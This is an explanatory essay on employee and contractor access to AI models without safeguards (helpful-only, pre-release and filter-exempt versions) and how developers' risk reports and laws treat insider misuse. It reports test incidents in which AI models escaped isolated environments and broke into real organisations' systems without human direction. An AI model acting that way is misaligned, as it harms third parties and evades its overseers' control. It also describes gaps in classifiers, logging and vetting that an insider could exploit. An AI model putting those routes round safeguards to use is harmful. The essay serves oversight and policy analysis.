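# Employee and contractor access to unmitigated AI models in misuse threat models

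## What an unmitigated model is, and why developers keep them

Companies such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, sell the public access to large language models with safeguards. A safeguard is any measure against misuse, from training a model to refuse certain requests to checking who holds an account. The companies also keep *unmitigated models*, which are versions that lack some or all of these safeguards. Many people use them in their ordinary work: employees, contractors, red-teamers (people who attack a model on the developer's behalf to find its weaknesses), outside evaluators and business partners. An *insider* is anyone with authorised access that the public lacks.

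Nearly all employees and contractors with access to unmitigated models have a good reason for it. But a developer estimating how much harm its models could help someone do has to include these people, so it needs to know exactly what they are using. "Unmitigated" can mean several quite different things.

### The layers of safeguard on a public model

During development, refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The training changes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so every copy of the model includes its effects. Removing them means producing a different version of the model.

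A *blocking classifier* is a program, separate from the model, that reads a conversation and stops it when the content looks dangerous. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's public report on its tests of that model, lists real-time classifiers and controls on who can be exempt from them as the safeguards against help with known chemical and biological weapons. Because of these exemptions, two people can use the same model on the same day with a classifier running for only one of them.

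Logging and review come later in the sequence. The developer keeps records of conversations, which people or programs search for signs of misuse. Often the model has already answered by then, but the developer can still cut the user off, which would be hard without those records. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

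Account checks determine who can use a model and what their account lets them do. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and anyone can use it. Organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work have to apply through a verification programme. For those customers, verification partly replaces the stronger safeguards.

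### Three ways for the safeguards to go missing

A *helpful-only model* is a version of a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic describes the helpful-only Mythos Preview in one place as a version without any safeguards and in another as a version with its "harmlessness safeguards removed". These descriptions mean different things, because a developer can still run a helpful-only model behind a classifier and log every conversation. A model with those safeguards would be much less useful to an attacker than one without them.

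A *pre-release model* is one that the developer uses internally, or shares with selected outsiders, before public release. This is the vaguest of the three cases, because the model may have all or only some of its refusal training, depending on the snapshot (a copy saved during training), and its safety classifiers may not be ready. It may also be more capable than anything on the market, so even with all its safeguards in place, it may give its users capabilities the public lacks.

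The remaining case is a released model with its filters off. It has the same weights that customers use and keeps its refusal training. Classifiers and logging are part of the software around the model, so one setting can be enough to turn both off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this is how Anthropic contractors came to use released models without biological classifiers or logging.

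| Version | Refusal training | Blocking classifiers | Logging and review | Account checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | Missing | Usually missing, though a developer can add them | Varies | The developer picks the users |
| Pre-release model | Partial or complete | Varies | Varies | A job or an agreement with the developer |
| Released model, filters off | In place | Off | On or off | An exemption from the filters |

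A label alone tells a reader little because so many of the table's cells read "varies". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations with identical weights, illustrates the problem. Its executive summary describes Mythos 5.1 as the model "with more permissive safeguards" in biology and cybersecurity, but ten pages later it states that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards". The second phrase must be loose wording, because the company also reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Someone who built a threat model on that phrase would wrongly assume that Mythos 5.1 is a helpful-only model. Writers can prevent this mistake only by naming the missing safeguards every time.

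### Claude Mythos Preview, February to April 2026

Mythos Preview shows how these versions exist side by side. Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be very capable, and for the first time it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use a model widely. The review was meant to assure the company that the model would not damage its own infrastructure. It was not designed to address what staff might do with the model.

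The first early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and its decision not to make it generally available. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and the company gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. By then, Anthropic's own staff were using it heavily for coding, generating data and other tasks, according to a companion report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). People inside the company therefore had, for six weeks before the announcement, a model whose hacking ability Anthropic later judged too risky for general release. Helpful-only snapshots also existed, and some testers used them.

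Six weeks of internal use is not unusual. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts the internal period for GPT-4 at roughly six months. For GPT-5, it gives only the three weeks during which the outside evaluator METR had access, and OpenAI may have started using the model earlier.

### Why developers need these versions

The strongest reason to keep an unmitigated model is to measure what the model can do. A model that declines a question about a pathogen scores zero on it, whether or not it could have answered. Anthropic therefore ran its automated chemical and biological tests on several snapshots of Mythos Preview, including a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score from each test as an estimate of the model's maximum capability. A developer that tested only the model with safeguards would learn how well those safeguards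 currently work, but little about what could happen if someone bypassed them.

Some of these measurements need people as well as test questions. An uplift trial measures *uplift*, the difference in how well people do at a harmful task with and without the model. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biology PhD graduates to construct catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, and had experts red-team it, including two specialists in chemical weapons defence. Because the trials and red-teaming took a long time, Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version from an earlier snapshot, after automated tests had suggested that its dangerous capabilities were comparable to the final model's.

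Developers can also use helpful-only models to train blocking classifiers. These classifiers learn from examples of the conversations they should stop, and a helpful-only model can write in bulk the examples that a different model would mostly refuse to produce.

Collecting human feedback is another reason to keep unmitigated models. Anthropic hires crowd workers through data-work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attempt attacks on its models. If a classifier cuts a conversation short, the worker has nothing to judge, so developers may be tempted to exempt all feedback work from the classifiers. This seems a weaker reason than measurement. Most feedback work need not involve weapons, so a weapons filter should rarely interrupt it.

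Researchers also want models with known faults. Anthropic has deliberately trained misaligned models, whose behaviour departs from what their developer intends, to study how the faults arise. A large share of internal use is unrelated to safety testing, and engineers use the newest model because it is the best one they have.

### Threat models and access conditions

A *threat model* describes who might cause which harm, with what access, skill and resources, and by what steps. One that Anthropic applies to Mythos Preview concerns individuals or groups "with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, who get significant help from the model to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. This threat model specifies the harm and the attacker's skill, but not which version of the model the attacker has.

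The *access condition* in a threat model specifies which people can use which model version, with which safeguards in force. It can completely change a threat model's conclusions. For example, a science graduate with a grudge who uses a public account has to get past refusal training and a classifier, and someone may read the logs afterwards. If she joins a red-teaming exercise with a helpful-only model, her skill and intentions are the same, but the refusals are gone and the other safeguards may be too.

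*Insider misuse* is harm that an insider causes by using the model itself, for example to plan an attack. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, list misuse alongside theft and sabotage as dangers to internal models. Theft takes the weights out of the developer's control, and the thief can then remove any remaining safeguards. Sabotage changes the model, for instance through poisoned training data, so that it later fails or misbehaves for others. An insider can misuse a model without stealing or changing it, just by typing a question and reading the answer, so protections against copying the weights do not stop her.

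Intruders pose a different problem from insiders because they have no authorisation. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), a small group in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. If the report is right, stronger access controls would have kept the group out, but such controls would not stop an insider who is authorised to use the model.

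Finally, a model can do harm that nobody asked for. Delaney and colleagues treat this as a separate threat from anything an insider does. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its risk assessment of harmful actions by Mythos Preview itself, which expressly excludes intentional misuse by people.

### The test incidents of July 2026

The best-known examples of harm by a model acting on its own are also the best public evidence that developers run models without safeguards. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal-only research prototype, had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced both models' refusals of hacking tasks and run them without its production classifiers to estimate the most they could do.

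Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed nine days later. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. These models had run without the usual classifiers and monitoring but had kept their safety training, so they were not helpful-only. The two companies had removed different safeguards, but a press report that "safeguards were off" would have been accurate for either.

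OpenAI and Anthropic both treat running models this way as normal practice. In its technical report, OpenAI says the Hugging Face break-in happened during "routine testing". Anthropic says it runs such evaluations without its public safeguards because it wants to measure the underlying model. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes a broader complaint from Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who told reporters that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" inside the labs. Chan did not tie this to a particular incident, so the companies' own accounts are stronger evidence here.

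The incidents provide almost no evidence about insider misuse. Nobody at OpenAI wanted Hugging Face attacked, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". Anthropic's case is slightly less clear-cut because its staff had told Claude to attack a target, but the target was fictional and the prompt wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. Anthropic regards the episode as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. Nobody used a model to hurt anyone in either case, so the incidents don't help estimate how often an employee might try.

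Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. If so, a person who wanted to carry out the same break-ins with the same set-up would not have run into those safeguards either.

### Testing without safeguards is not the same as stating who has access

System cards often include phrases such as "we used the helpful-only model", which usually just describe a test setting. A reader could easily mistake them for a sign that the developer has considered misuse by insiders.

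The Mythos Preview card shows how such a measurement is used. Anthropic finds that the model can give specific, actionable information that may save even experts substantial time, so it applies strong classifiers and controls on exemptions. Given those and some further protections, it concludes that the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons is "very low but not negligible". This reasoning is sensible for users who are subject to the classifiers. For users who aren't, the conclusion needs some other support, perhaps that they are few, or that the company has vetted them and monitors what they do. That support may well exist, but tests of the model cannot supply it, however thorough they are, because it depends on facts about people.

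In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic notes that external evaluators test different iterations of a model, for example "with harmlessness training, without it, or both". This is presented as a point about method, but it also means that people outside the company have used versions with no harmlessness training. To describe the access conditions fully, one would also need to know how many people had these versions, for how long, and whether classifiers and logging were running while they used them.

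## Why published assessments often leave out insiders

Developers rarely publish those facts. Their documents on severe risks are mainly safety frameworks, which set out in advance which safeguards different capabilities would require, and assessments of the models they have built. In the parts on chemical and biological weapons, the attacker is nearly always a member of the public with an account or a thief who has taken the weights. Insiders to whom the company gave access rarely appear.

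Some documents say openly that they exclude insiders, so readers at least know the assessment doesn't cover them. When a document doesn't mention insiders, it is harder to tell why. The authors may have judged the risk to be small, dealt with it in text that outsiders can't see, or never thought of it.

### Documents that exclude insiders openly

The clearest exclusion is in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model in February 2026. The report covers only harm that comes largely from the model's own actions, and excludes cases where "intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role". That is a sensible boundary for a report about sabotage by models, and the introduction makes clear that the risk rating of "very low but not negligible" doesn't cover an employee with a grudge. But another document then has to assess the risk from employees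 and other people who misuse the model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the company's activities as a whole, including models that it runs only internally, but it excludes some attackers in an appendix on a tier of protections called ASL-3. Anthropic applies ASL-3 to models that could give attackers meaningful help "if fully accessible". The protections are meant to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and to stop most attackers from stealing the weights. For both aims, Anthropic puts "sophisticated insiders" out of scope, along with state programmes that target the company specifically and about ten other groups with state-level resources.

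Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer could qualify without any talent for deception, although the word "sophisticated" suggests a trained spy, and Delaney and colleagues give the example of insiders who work with a foreign intelligence service. A contractor who only uses a chat window probably would not qualify, so she would count as an unsophisticated insider. Anthropic says ASL-3 protects against unsophisticated insiders, but it says so in a passage about the security of the weights, and she could misuse the model without stealing them.

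The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, limits *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) to safeguards on the model and the system around it. The Forum states that this scope excludes organisational security, risk governance and safety culture. Most controls on staff would fall under those headings. The Forum does discuss access controls, such as user verification and tiered access, which a developer could apply to employees as well as customers.

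### Documents with little or nothing on insiders

In its February report's chapter on known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic describes the attackers as individuals or small groups with limited resources. It lists eight ways they could get sustained help from a protected model, one of which it redacted. They might use a publicly known jailbreak (a prompting method that gets round a model's safeguards), discover one themselves, or buy one. They might also exploit a trusted customer's exemption from the classifiers, steal the weights, use a copy that someone else stole, or ask innocent-looking questions and put the answers together.

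None of the seven readable routes involves an employee, contractor or red-teamer. The redacted route might, and Anthropic also redacted a section on safeguards and an entire appendix, citing public safety. Readers therefore can't tell from the public text alone whether the company had analysed misuse by its own staff. In August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", which means the people on those platforms were missing from the analysis itself, not just from the published version.

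Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, omits employee misuse of internal tools from its recommended standard for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Under the version in force since July 2026, the developer should make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Product surfaces are the apps and programming interfaces that customers use. An employee who misuses an internal tool takes neither route, so a developer could fully meet this standard without any controls on its staff.

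Anthropic's policy sets a much better standard for insiders, but for a different danger, AI that can largely automate research in fields such as AI itself. Once AI can do this, Anthropic recommends that developers show that even malicious employees "with maximal levels of access" would get no significant help towards a catastrophe. Developers would have to account for internal tools that have fewer restrictions than their public products. Anthropic expects this to require compartments, controls or monitoring that apply to everyone, including the chief executive. The standard is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own. It does plan, at that stage, to log all critical development work and search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, human or AI.

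A model can help a staff biologist grow a pathogen well before it triggers the one standard that covers insiders. Anthropic applies that standard only once AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic said in February that its ASL-3 models might already be past the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. In August, according to The Next Web, it put the speed-up in its own research at less than double.

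OpenAI's wording comes closest to including insiders. In its Preparedness Framework, as Delaney and colleagues quote it, the company wants safeguards to be robust to malicious actors, "either internal or external". This is an aim rather than a test, and other rules in the framework are hard to reconcile with it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' frameworks, reproduces those rules. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help with a known weapon. OpenAI then requires strong safeguards before it deploys the model, but only security controls while it develops it. It requires safeguards during development only at the "Critical" level, for example when a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. Unless "deploys" includes giving staff access to a model,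 a High model could circulate inside the company without any safeguards against misuse.

The thresholds that METR reproduces from other companies mostly describe attackers by skill and resources. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "low to medium resourced actors", while Meta's scenarios range from small cells with low or moderate skill to well-resourced expert groups. xAI separates malicious use from loss of control. An insider could fit any of these descriptions of attackers, but the definitions don't specify what access the attacker has, so a reader can't tell whether a classifier screens the attacker's requests.

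Delaney and colleagues give the companies more credit, writing that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reflect both of the threats they study, misbehaving models and insiders. The passages they cite support this only for OpenAI, because those from Anthropic and Google DeepMind are about models that sabotage their developer or undermine human control.

### Assessments follow public release

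Developers seldom explain why they leave insiders out. Some of the reasons below are visible in what the companies have written or how they organise their assessments, and others are guesses about their motives.

The link between risk assessments and public release is well documented. Anthropic promises a new analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, and those risks include chemical and biological weapons. For a model it deploys only internally, only the dangers of misalignment and automated research trigger an analysis. A new internal model that was far more useful for making a chemical or biological weapon, but no more dangerous in other respects, would therefore need no analysis until its public release.

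There are good reasons to focus assessments on releases. A release happens on a definite date and can take a model from thousands of users to millions. Assessors could not run an uplift trial on every internal model, because these models change all the time through short-lived variants and experiments, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge.

Their proposal avoids this problem by changing what triggers a report. A developer would report on an internal system, such as a helpful-only model, if it posed a higher risk than anything the developer had released. Adding a single tool or fixing a bug would not trigger a report. Reporting on the riskiest internal model would usually be enough. Quarterly updates would catch small changes that add up, a problem for which they cite Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). If a change significantly undermined the previous safety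 argument, the developer would have 14 days to write a new one. This seems workable, and much less work than assessing every variant.

The proposal also covers released models that staff can use with reduced filters, because Delaney and colleagues count this as "internal use". A release-based assessment would cover the same model only in the form that customers use. Alan Chan of GovAI has similarly pointed out that published tests may not represent internal use.

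### Insiders are few and trusted

We can only infer that developers consider staff too few or too trustworthy to matter, since none of the documents above contains that argument. Anthropic's February report gives the inference a little support. In it, the company says it filters the data used for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) in its products. For its less capable models, it will consider switching this safeguard off, but only in especially low-risk cases "that involve company personnel".

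The belief that insiders pose little risk is partly reasonable. Very few people want to commit mass murder, so a group a thousand times smaller than the public should contain far fewer of them. Employees have also been interviewed, have colleagues who might notice a change in them, and can't easily hide their identities.

But this argument depends on how many insiders there are, and the companies haven't published those numbers. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report roughly how many employees and contractors have each level of access, with a separate count for versions with reduced filters. They also ask how many people each company's insider-risk process flagged. Without such a count, a company can believe it has few insiders because it has overlooked most of them, as Anthropic had with its feedback platforms.

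Anthropic had already made the kind of argument that is missing here, but about its customers. The February report gives the number of users exempt from its classifiers: up to 10,000 at one life sciences company and a few hundred elsewhere. Another product is open only to people with US security clearances who work on isolated government networks. Anthropic vets exempt customers by hand, and since November 2025 it has granted exemptions within large organisations to named individuals rather than to everyone. Parts of this argument are open to objection, since Anthropic itself notes that millions of people hold such clearances, and it does not monitor how they use the government product. But readers can at least assess the argument, and the company could have written a similar paragraph about its staff and contractors.

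### Security teams own the problem

The documents partly support the explanation that assessments leave out insiders because security is handled separately. The Frontier Model Forum treats organisational security as its own subject, and Anthropic defines its types of insider in an appendix on protecting model weights. Dividing the work makes sense, since a specialist who can judge a model's answers about virology may not know how to run a background check.

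However, the security team is protecting the model's weights. Anthropic lists its main controls in the same appendix. Limits on network traffic slow the transfer of weights, which run to several terabytes, and a second employee has to approve access to them. Staff devices run only approved software, and stolen credentials don't work from outside approved networks. These are good defences against theft, but none of them stops an employee from reading a model's answers at work.

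Monitoring for misbehaving models leaves a similar gap. For more than 90% of Anthropic employees, an AI supervisor checks at least a tenth of the code edits and commands that Claude carries out for them. Anthropic built this supervisor to catch misaligned actions, so it could easily miss a model that is following a malicious employee's instructions.

Anthropic has other systems that screen for misuse such as bioweapons development. In the sabotage appendix of its February report, it says these run "heavily but not universally" on internal traffic. This may be the report's most important remark for anyone concerned with insider misuse, but Anthropic doesn't say which traffic the systems miss. Assigning each danger to a separate team can work only if one of those teams is responsible for finding that out.

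### Insiders gain little over public models

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with public models and other tools. Delaney and colleagues think it is the right test for internal models. In their view, a developer should argue that its internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available systems. If a malicious employee could get the same help from a model on her home computer, her access at work adds little risk.

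This explanation is also an inference, since no developer in these documents gives it as a reason for leaving insiders out. The argument holds for weak models. Anthropic writes that models in its lower tier, ASL-2, contribute little catastrophic risk "even if fully accessible" to attackers. That conclusion doesn't depend on any safeguard, so it covers insiders even though it doesn't mention them.

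For ASL-3 models, the argument that insiders gain almost nothing from unmitigated access conflicts with Anthropic's own definition. The company gives these models stronger protections because they could provide meaningful help with misuse if fully accessible, and an insider with an unmitigated version has something close to full access. The public uses the same model behind filters, so it is hard to see how a developer could claim both that the filters prevent a lot of harm and that insiders gain almost nothing by working without them.

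The choice of baseline also matters. In its February report, Anthropic uses "marginal" to describe the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems. This baseline is fair for comparing companies but works poorly for insiders, because an employee of one company can't normally use another company's unmitigated models. The relevant comparison for an insider is with what she could use if she lost her job.

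### Spies are too hard to stop

The only reason Anthropic gives explicitly is that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Delaney and colleagues agree that the problem is hard and add that even world-class personnel security could not eliminate it. Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting this limit, since a promise to stop everyone would be worth very little.

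A security standard can leave out attackers it cannot stop, but an estimate of risk has to include them because they still contribute to the risk. If anything, a group that the defences can't handle should make the estimate higher. Anthropic's exclusion applies to the security standard, and it would be a mistake to carry it over into the rating for chemical and biological weapons.

Spies are also an odd focus for the whole discussion. Delaney and colleagues list personal grievances and misguided ideology alongside espionage among insiders' motives. Someone with a grievance usually has no intelligence service supporting her, and a classifier or the knowledge that a colleague reads the logs might well stop her. An intelligence service with an agent inside a developer would probably rather have the weights, which it could use for years, than the answers to some questions. The people most likely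 to misuse a model by prompting it are therefore mostly people a company can do something about today.

### Admitting the gap is embarrassing

Developers may leave out insiders to avoid bad publicity, though this is an inference, since no company is likely to give that reason in writing. A developer that publishes the number of people with unfiltered access invites bad headlines, while a rival with worse controls looks safer by keeping quiet. In the *Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledges removing commercially sensitive material where it saw too little public benefit in disclosure. Commercial interests therefore affect what readers see, but the removals don't show that the company hid anything merely because it was embarrassing.

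Anthropic's later behaviour counts against the theory, at least in its own case. It disclosed the problem with its feedback platforms in August, partly so that other developers would check for the same gap. The Next Web reports that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Embarrassment could explain that, but rivals may also have had no such gap or not have looked for one.

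Delaney and colleagues suggest two changes that would make it less damaging for companies to be honest about gaps in their assessments. Companies would all use a common template, so that none stands out for having answered a particular question. They would also have to explain what they leave out, because readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. A sentence such as "we did not assess misuse by contractors" would do a company little damage if its competitors had to answer the same question.

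### Secrecy and the confidential annex

Secrecy is the most serious reason, because disclosure could help an attacker. If a developer admits that it keeps no logs for a particular tool, a malicious employee learns which tool to use. Anthropic allows itself to redact information that people could exploit to cause harm, although it doesn't give this as its reason for saying so little about insiders. Delaney and colleagues apply the argument to insiders specifically, saying that details of who qualifies for access, how monitoring works and how the company vets people could all guide an attacker. They compare such details to the results of penetration tests, in which a company hires people to break into its systems. Companies rarely publish those results.

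Redacting a public report gives limited protection against employees, because many of them can still read the redacted details. Anthropic's policy is to share the final, unredacted version of each risk report with at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version with all staff who hold its regular internal clearance. It also gave its technical employees the redacted passages of the *Sabotage Risk Report*. There is good reason to share this material, since employees can object if the public version is misleading. But redaction then mainly keeps the details from outsiders, including contractors and people hoping to be hired.

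Delaney and colleagues propose that developers report on insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, separate from their report on misbehaving models. The annex would cover three subjects:

- **Means:** how much more an internal model helps with a weapon than public models do, and whether it refuses clearly harmful requests from authorised staff.
- **Motive:** how the company checks people before hiring them for high-risk roles, who has broken security rules, and how many people it has flagged as a concern.
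- **Opportunity:** who can use which models, whether the company logs every interaction, and how its defences performed in tests that simulated a malicious insider.

In the case of Anthropic's February report, a confidential annex could not have described the feedback platforms if nobody at the company had thought of them as a risk. But the proposed list includes the number of employees and contractors who can use model versions with reduced filters, and finding that number might well have led the company to the platforms. This is a good argument for a fixed list of questions, but it does little to support confidentiality, since a public list would have prompted the same search.

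Confidentiality also has drawbacks. Delaney and colleagues concede that reporting is useful only to the extent that the regulator can assess what it receives. The regulator's copy would be one more document that could leak. If a company published a rating of "very low" but kept the supporting evidence in the annex, outside researchers could not check the rating.

The proposal probably keeps too much secret. Delaney and colleagues intend their evidence on insiders, including the number of people with access, primarily for regulators. But an attacker learns almost nothing from the fact that an assessment includes contractors, or that roughly 300 people can use a helpful-only model, compared with what he would learn from a list of unmonitored tools. A developer could publish which groups the assessment includes and how many people have access, and put details such as unmonitored tools in the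 annex. Readers would then at least know whom the public rating covers. Anthropic already follows a version of this principle by promising to disclose the existence of every redaction.

Outside reviewers can also check secret evidence. Anthropic plans to give independent reviewers nearly complete versions of its risk reports and let them publish their opinions, including on whether the redactions hide anything important. A reviewer could confirm that the analysis of insiders exists and is sound without revealing its contents. But the policy requires such a review only if a heavily redacted report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight powers at Anthropic, requests one. According to The Next Web, the Trust had not done so by the time of the August report.

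### What the laws require

The annex would work better if regulators could require it. Delaney and colleagues examine three sets of rules that touch on internal use. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act have almost the same wording. Both require each developer of the most advanced models to publish a framework describing, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models".

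An employee who plans an attack with an internal model is using it internally, so the clause seems to cover insider misuse, but its only example is a model that circumvents oversight. A developer could write only about misbehaving models and claim to have addressed internal use. Both laws also require developers to consider whether their safeguards are adequate before using a model extensively inside the company, and to report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

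Neither law sets a minimum standard for the developer's plan. Delaney and colleagues explain that a company has to describe its practices and then follow its own description. A framework with one vague sentence about staff might therefore comply. A cautious legal department has a reason to promise little, because the company would have to implement any strict controls it promised.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is its response to SB 53. Anthropic's short outline of the framework lists cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons threats, sabotage by AI, loss of control, protection of model weights and response to safety incidents, but it doesn't list misuse by staff separately. The framework could still cover staff misuse under the weapons threats, so the outline is only weak evidence of a gap.

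The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce risks from the development and use of their most advanced general-purpose models, but it does not specify whether this includes internal use. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way of complying with the Act, defines use as including use "by the Signatory or other actors", which should cover employees and contractors.

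Appendix 4.4 of the Code requires companies to "protect against insider threats", the most direct wording in any of the three sets of rules. Its examples are exfiltration and sabotage carried out by models. The word "including" introduces them, so the appendix covers other threats too. But a company could still read the requirement as only about protecting its systems and weights, and do nothing about an employee who asks a model for help with a weapon.

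Measure 7.2 of the Code may matter more, because it requires a detailed justification of why the risks from a model are acceptable. If internal use counts as use, that justification has to hold for people who work without the public safeguards. The Code makes allowances for models that are as safe as one already assessed, but a helpful-only version would be hard to describe that way. Delaney and colleagues call the Code's application to internal use arguable. They also acknowledge that their recommendations on insiders go beyond current industry practice, and they defend them on grounds of safety rather than law.

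## The contractor accounts Anthropic ran without biological filters, 2025–2026

Anthropic's feedback platforms are the best-documented case of an assessment that left out a large group of insiders. In its second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, the company disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. It also reported that a few contractors had used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic found no clear sign in either case that anyone had sought help with a weapon. It had published its February rating of the risk while the classifiers were still not running on the platforms, and it has since corrected that rating.

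### Who could use the models

Anthropic introduced its stronger weapons safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution. According to The Next Web, the blocking classifiers did not run on any human-feedback traffic from then until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access during that period and generated about 133 million exchanges, an average of more than 2,600 each, though the number presumably varied widely from person to person.

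The vast majority of these workers could hold open-ended conversations and ask whatever they liked, whereas someone who only picks the better of two prepared answers can't steer a model towards pathogens.

Anthropic left the vetting to outside vendors. It writes that many of them "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB stands for chemical and biological. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's categories, describes CB-1 as the threat model for known weapons and people with basic technical backgrounds. A CB-1 threat actor is therefore someone with basic technical skills who intends serious harm. A vendor would struggle to identify such a person from a CV, because a science degree is also a good qualification for this kind of work.

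Anthropic writes in a footnote that before April 2026, a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Red-teamers make dangerous requests as part of their job, so the actor would have had little need to explain them.

The models she used would still have had some refusal training, but it is hard to say how much protection this gave. Developers collect feedback partly to train unfinished models, so some models on the platforms may have had only part of their refusal training. Red-teamers also practise getting past refusals.

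### Why nobody noticed

The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking conversations and also switched off their logging, so flagged traffic, in Anthropic's words, "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

The setting turned off logging as well as blocking, so the platforms produced no alerts. Anyone who relied on alerts could not tell whether workers had asked about weapons during the eleven months of unfiltered conversations. If the setting had turned off only the blocking, workers could still have had dangerous conversations, but the platforms would have logged them for someone to review.

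Complaints were unlikely to reveal the problem, because few people complain when a classifier blocks nothing. There was also no sudden drop in blocked conversations, because the classifiers had never run on these platforms. A single test question from a contractor's account could have exposed the problem, but someone first had to think of testing the platforms.

The word "internal" may have made that less likely. Anyone who heard that internal traffic was exempt from the classifiers would probably have pictured Anthropic's own employees, a much smaller group than the exemption covered. The setting applied to tens of thousands of people whom the company had not vetted.

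### What the transcript review found

Anthropic still had raw transcripts, so it could look for misuse afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn from the affected period, meaning every message that a person had sent, and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Staff then read some of them:

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number flagged | Number staff read |
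|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 | Not stated in press accounts |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they are known to have read. They found what Anthropic calls a handful of potentially dual-use conversations, whose content could serve legitimate or harmful work.

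The most reassuring finding is that Sonnet 5 flagged only 62 transcripts, from about 133 million exchanges, that had no connection with red-teaming or Anthropic's own teams. Staff read all 62. If ordinary feedback workers had often asked openly for help with biological weapons, this review would very probably have caught it.

The review gives much less detail about the other two groups. Neither The Next Web nor *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's post, states whether anyone read the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams, which make up almost two-thirds of the total. Most were probably legitimate, since testing a biological safeguard requires typing dangerous questions. But employees are insiders too, and if reviewers set these transcripts aside because of who wrote them, they assumed that staff were innocent without checking.

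The red-teaming transcripts matter even more, because Anthropic itself identified a red-teaming job as a way for an attacker to get access. An attacker's transcripts would have looked like red-teaming, and staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If one of the 378 had been a real attempt to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have had a 92% chance of missing it. Even with 35 such attempts, the sample would have missed all of them about one time in twenty. The sample is therefore good evidence against widespread misuse by red-teamers, but weak evidence against misuse by one or two of them. Reading all 378 might not have ruled out misuse either, because a red-teamer doing her job and one who plans to use the answers can type the same words.

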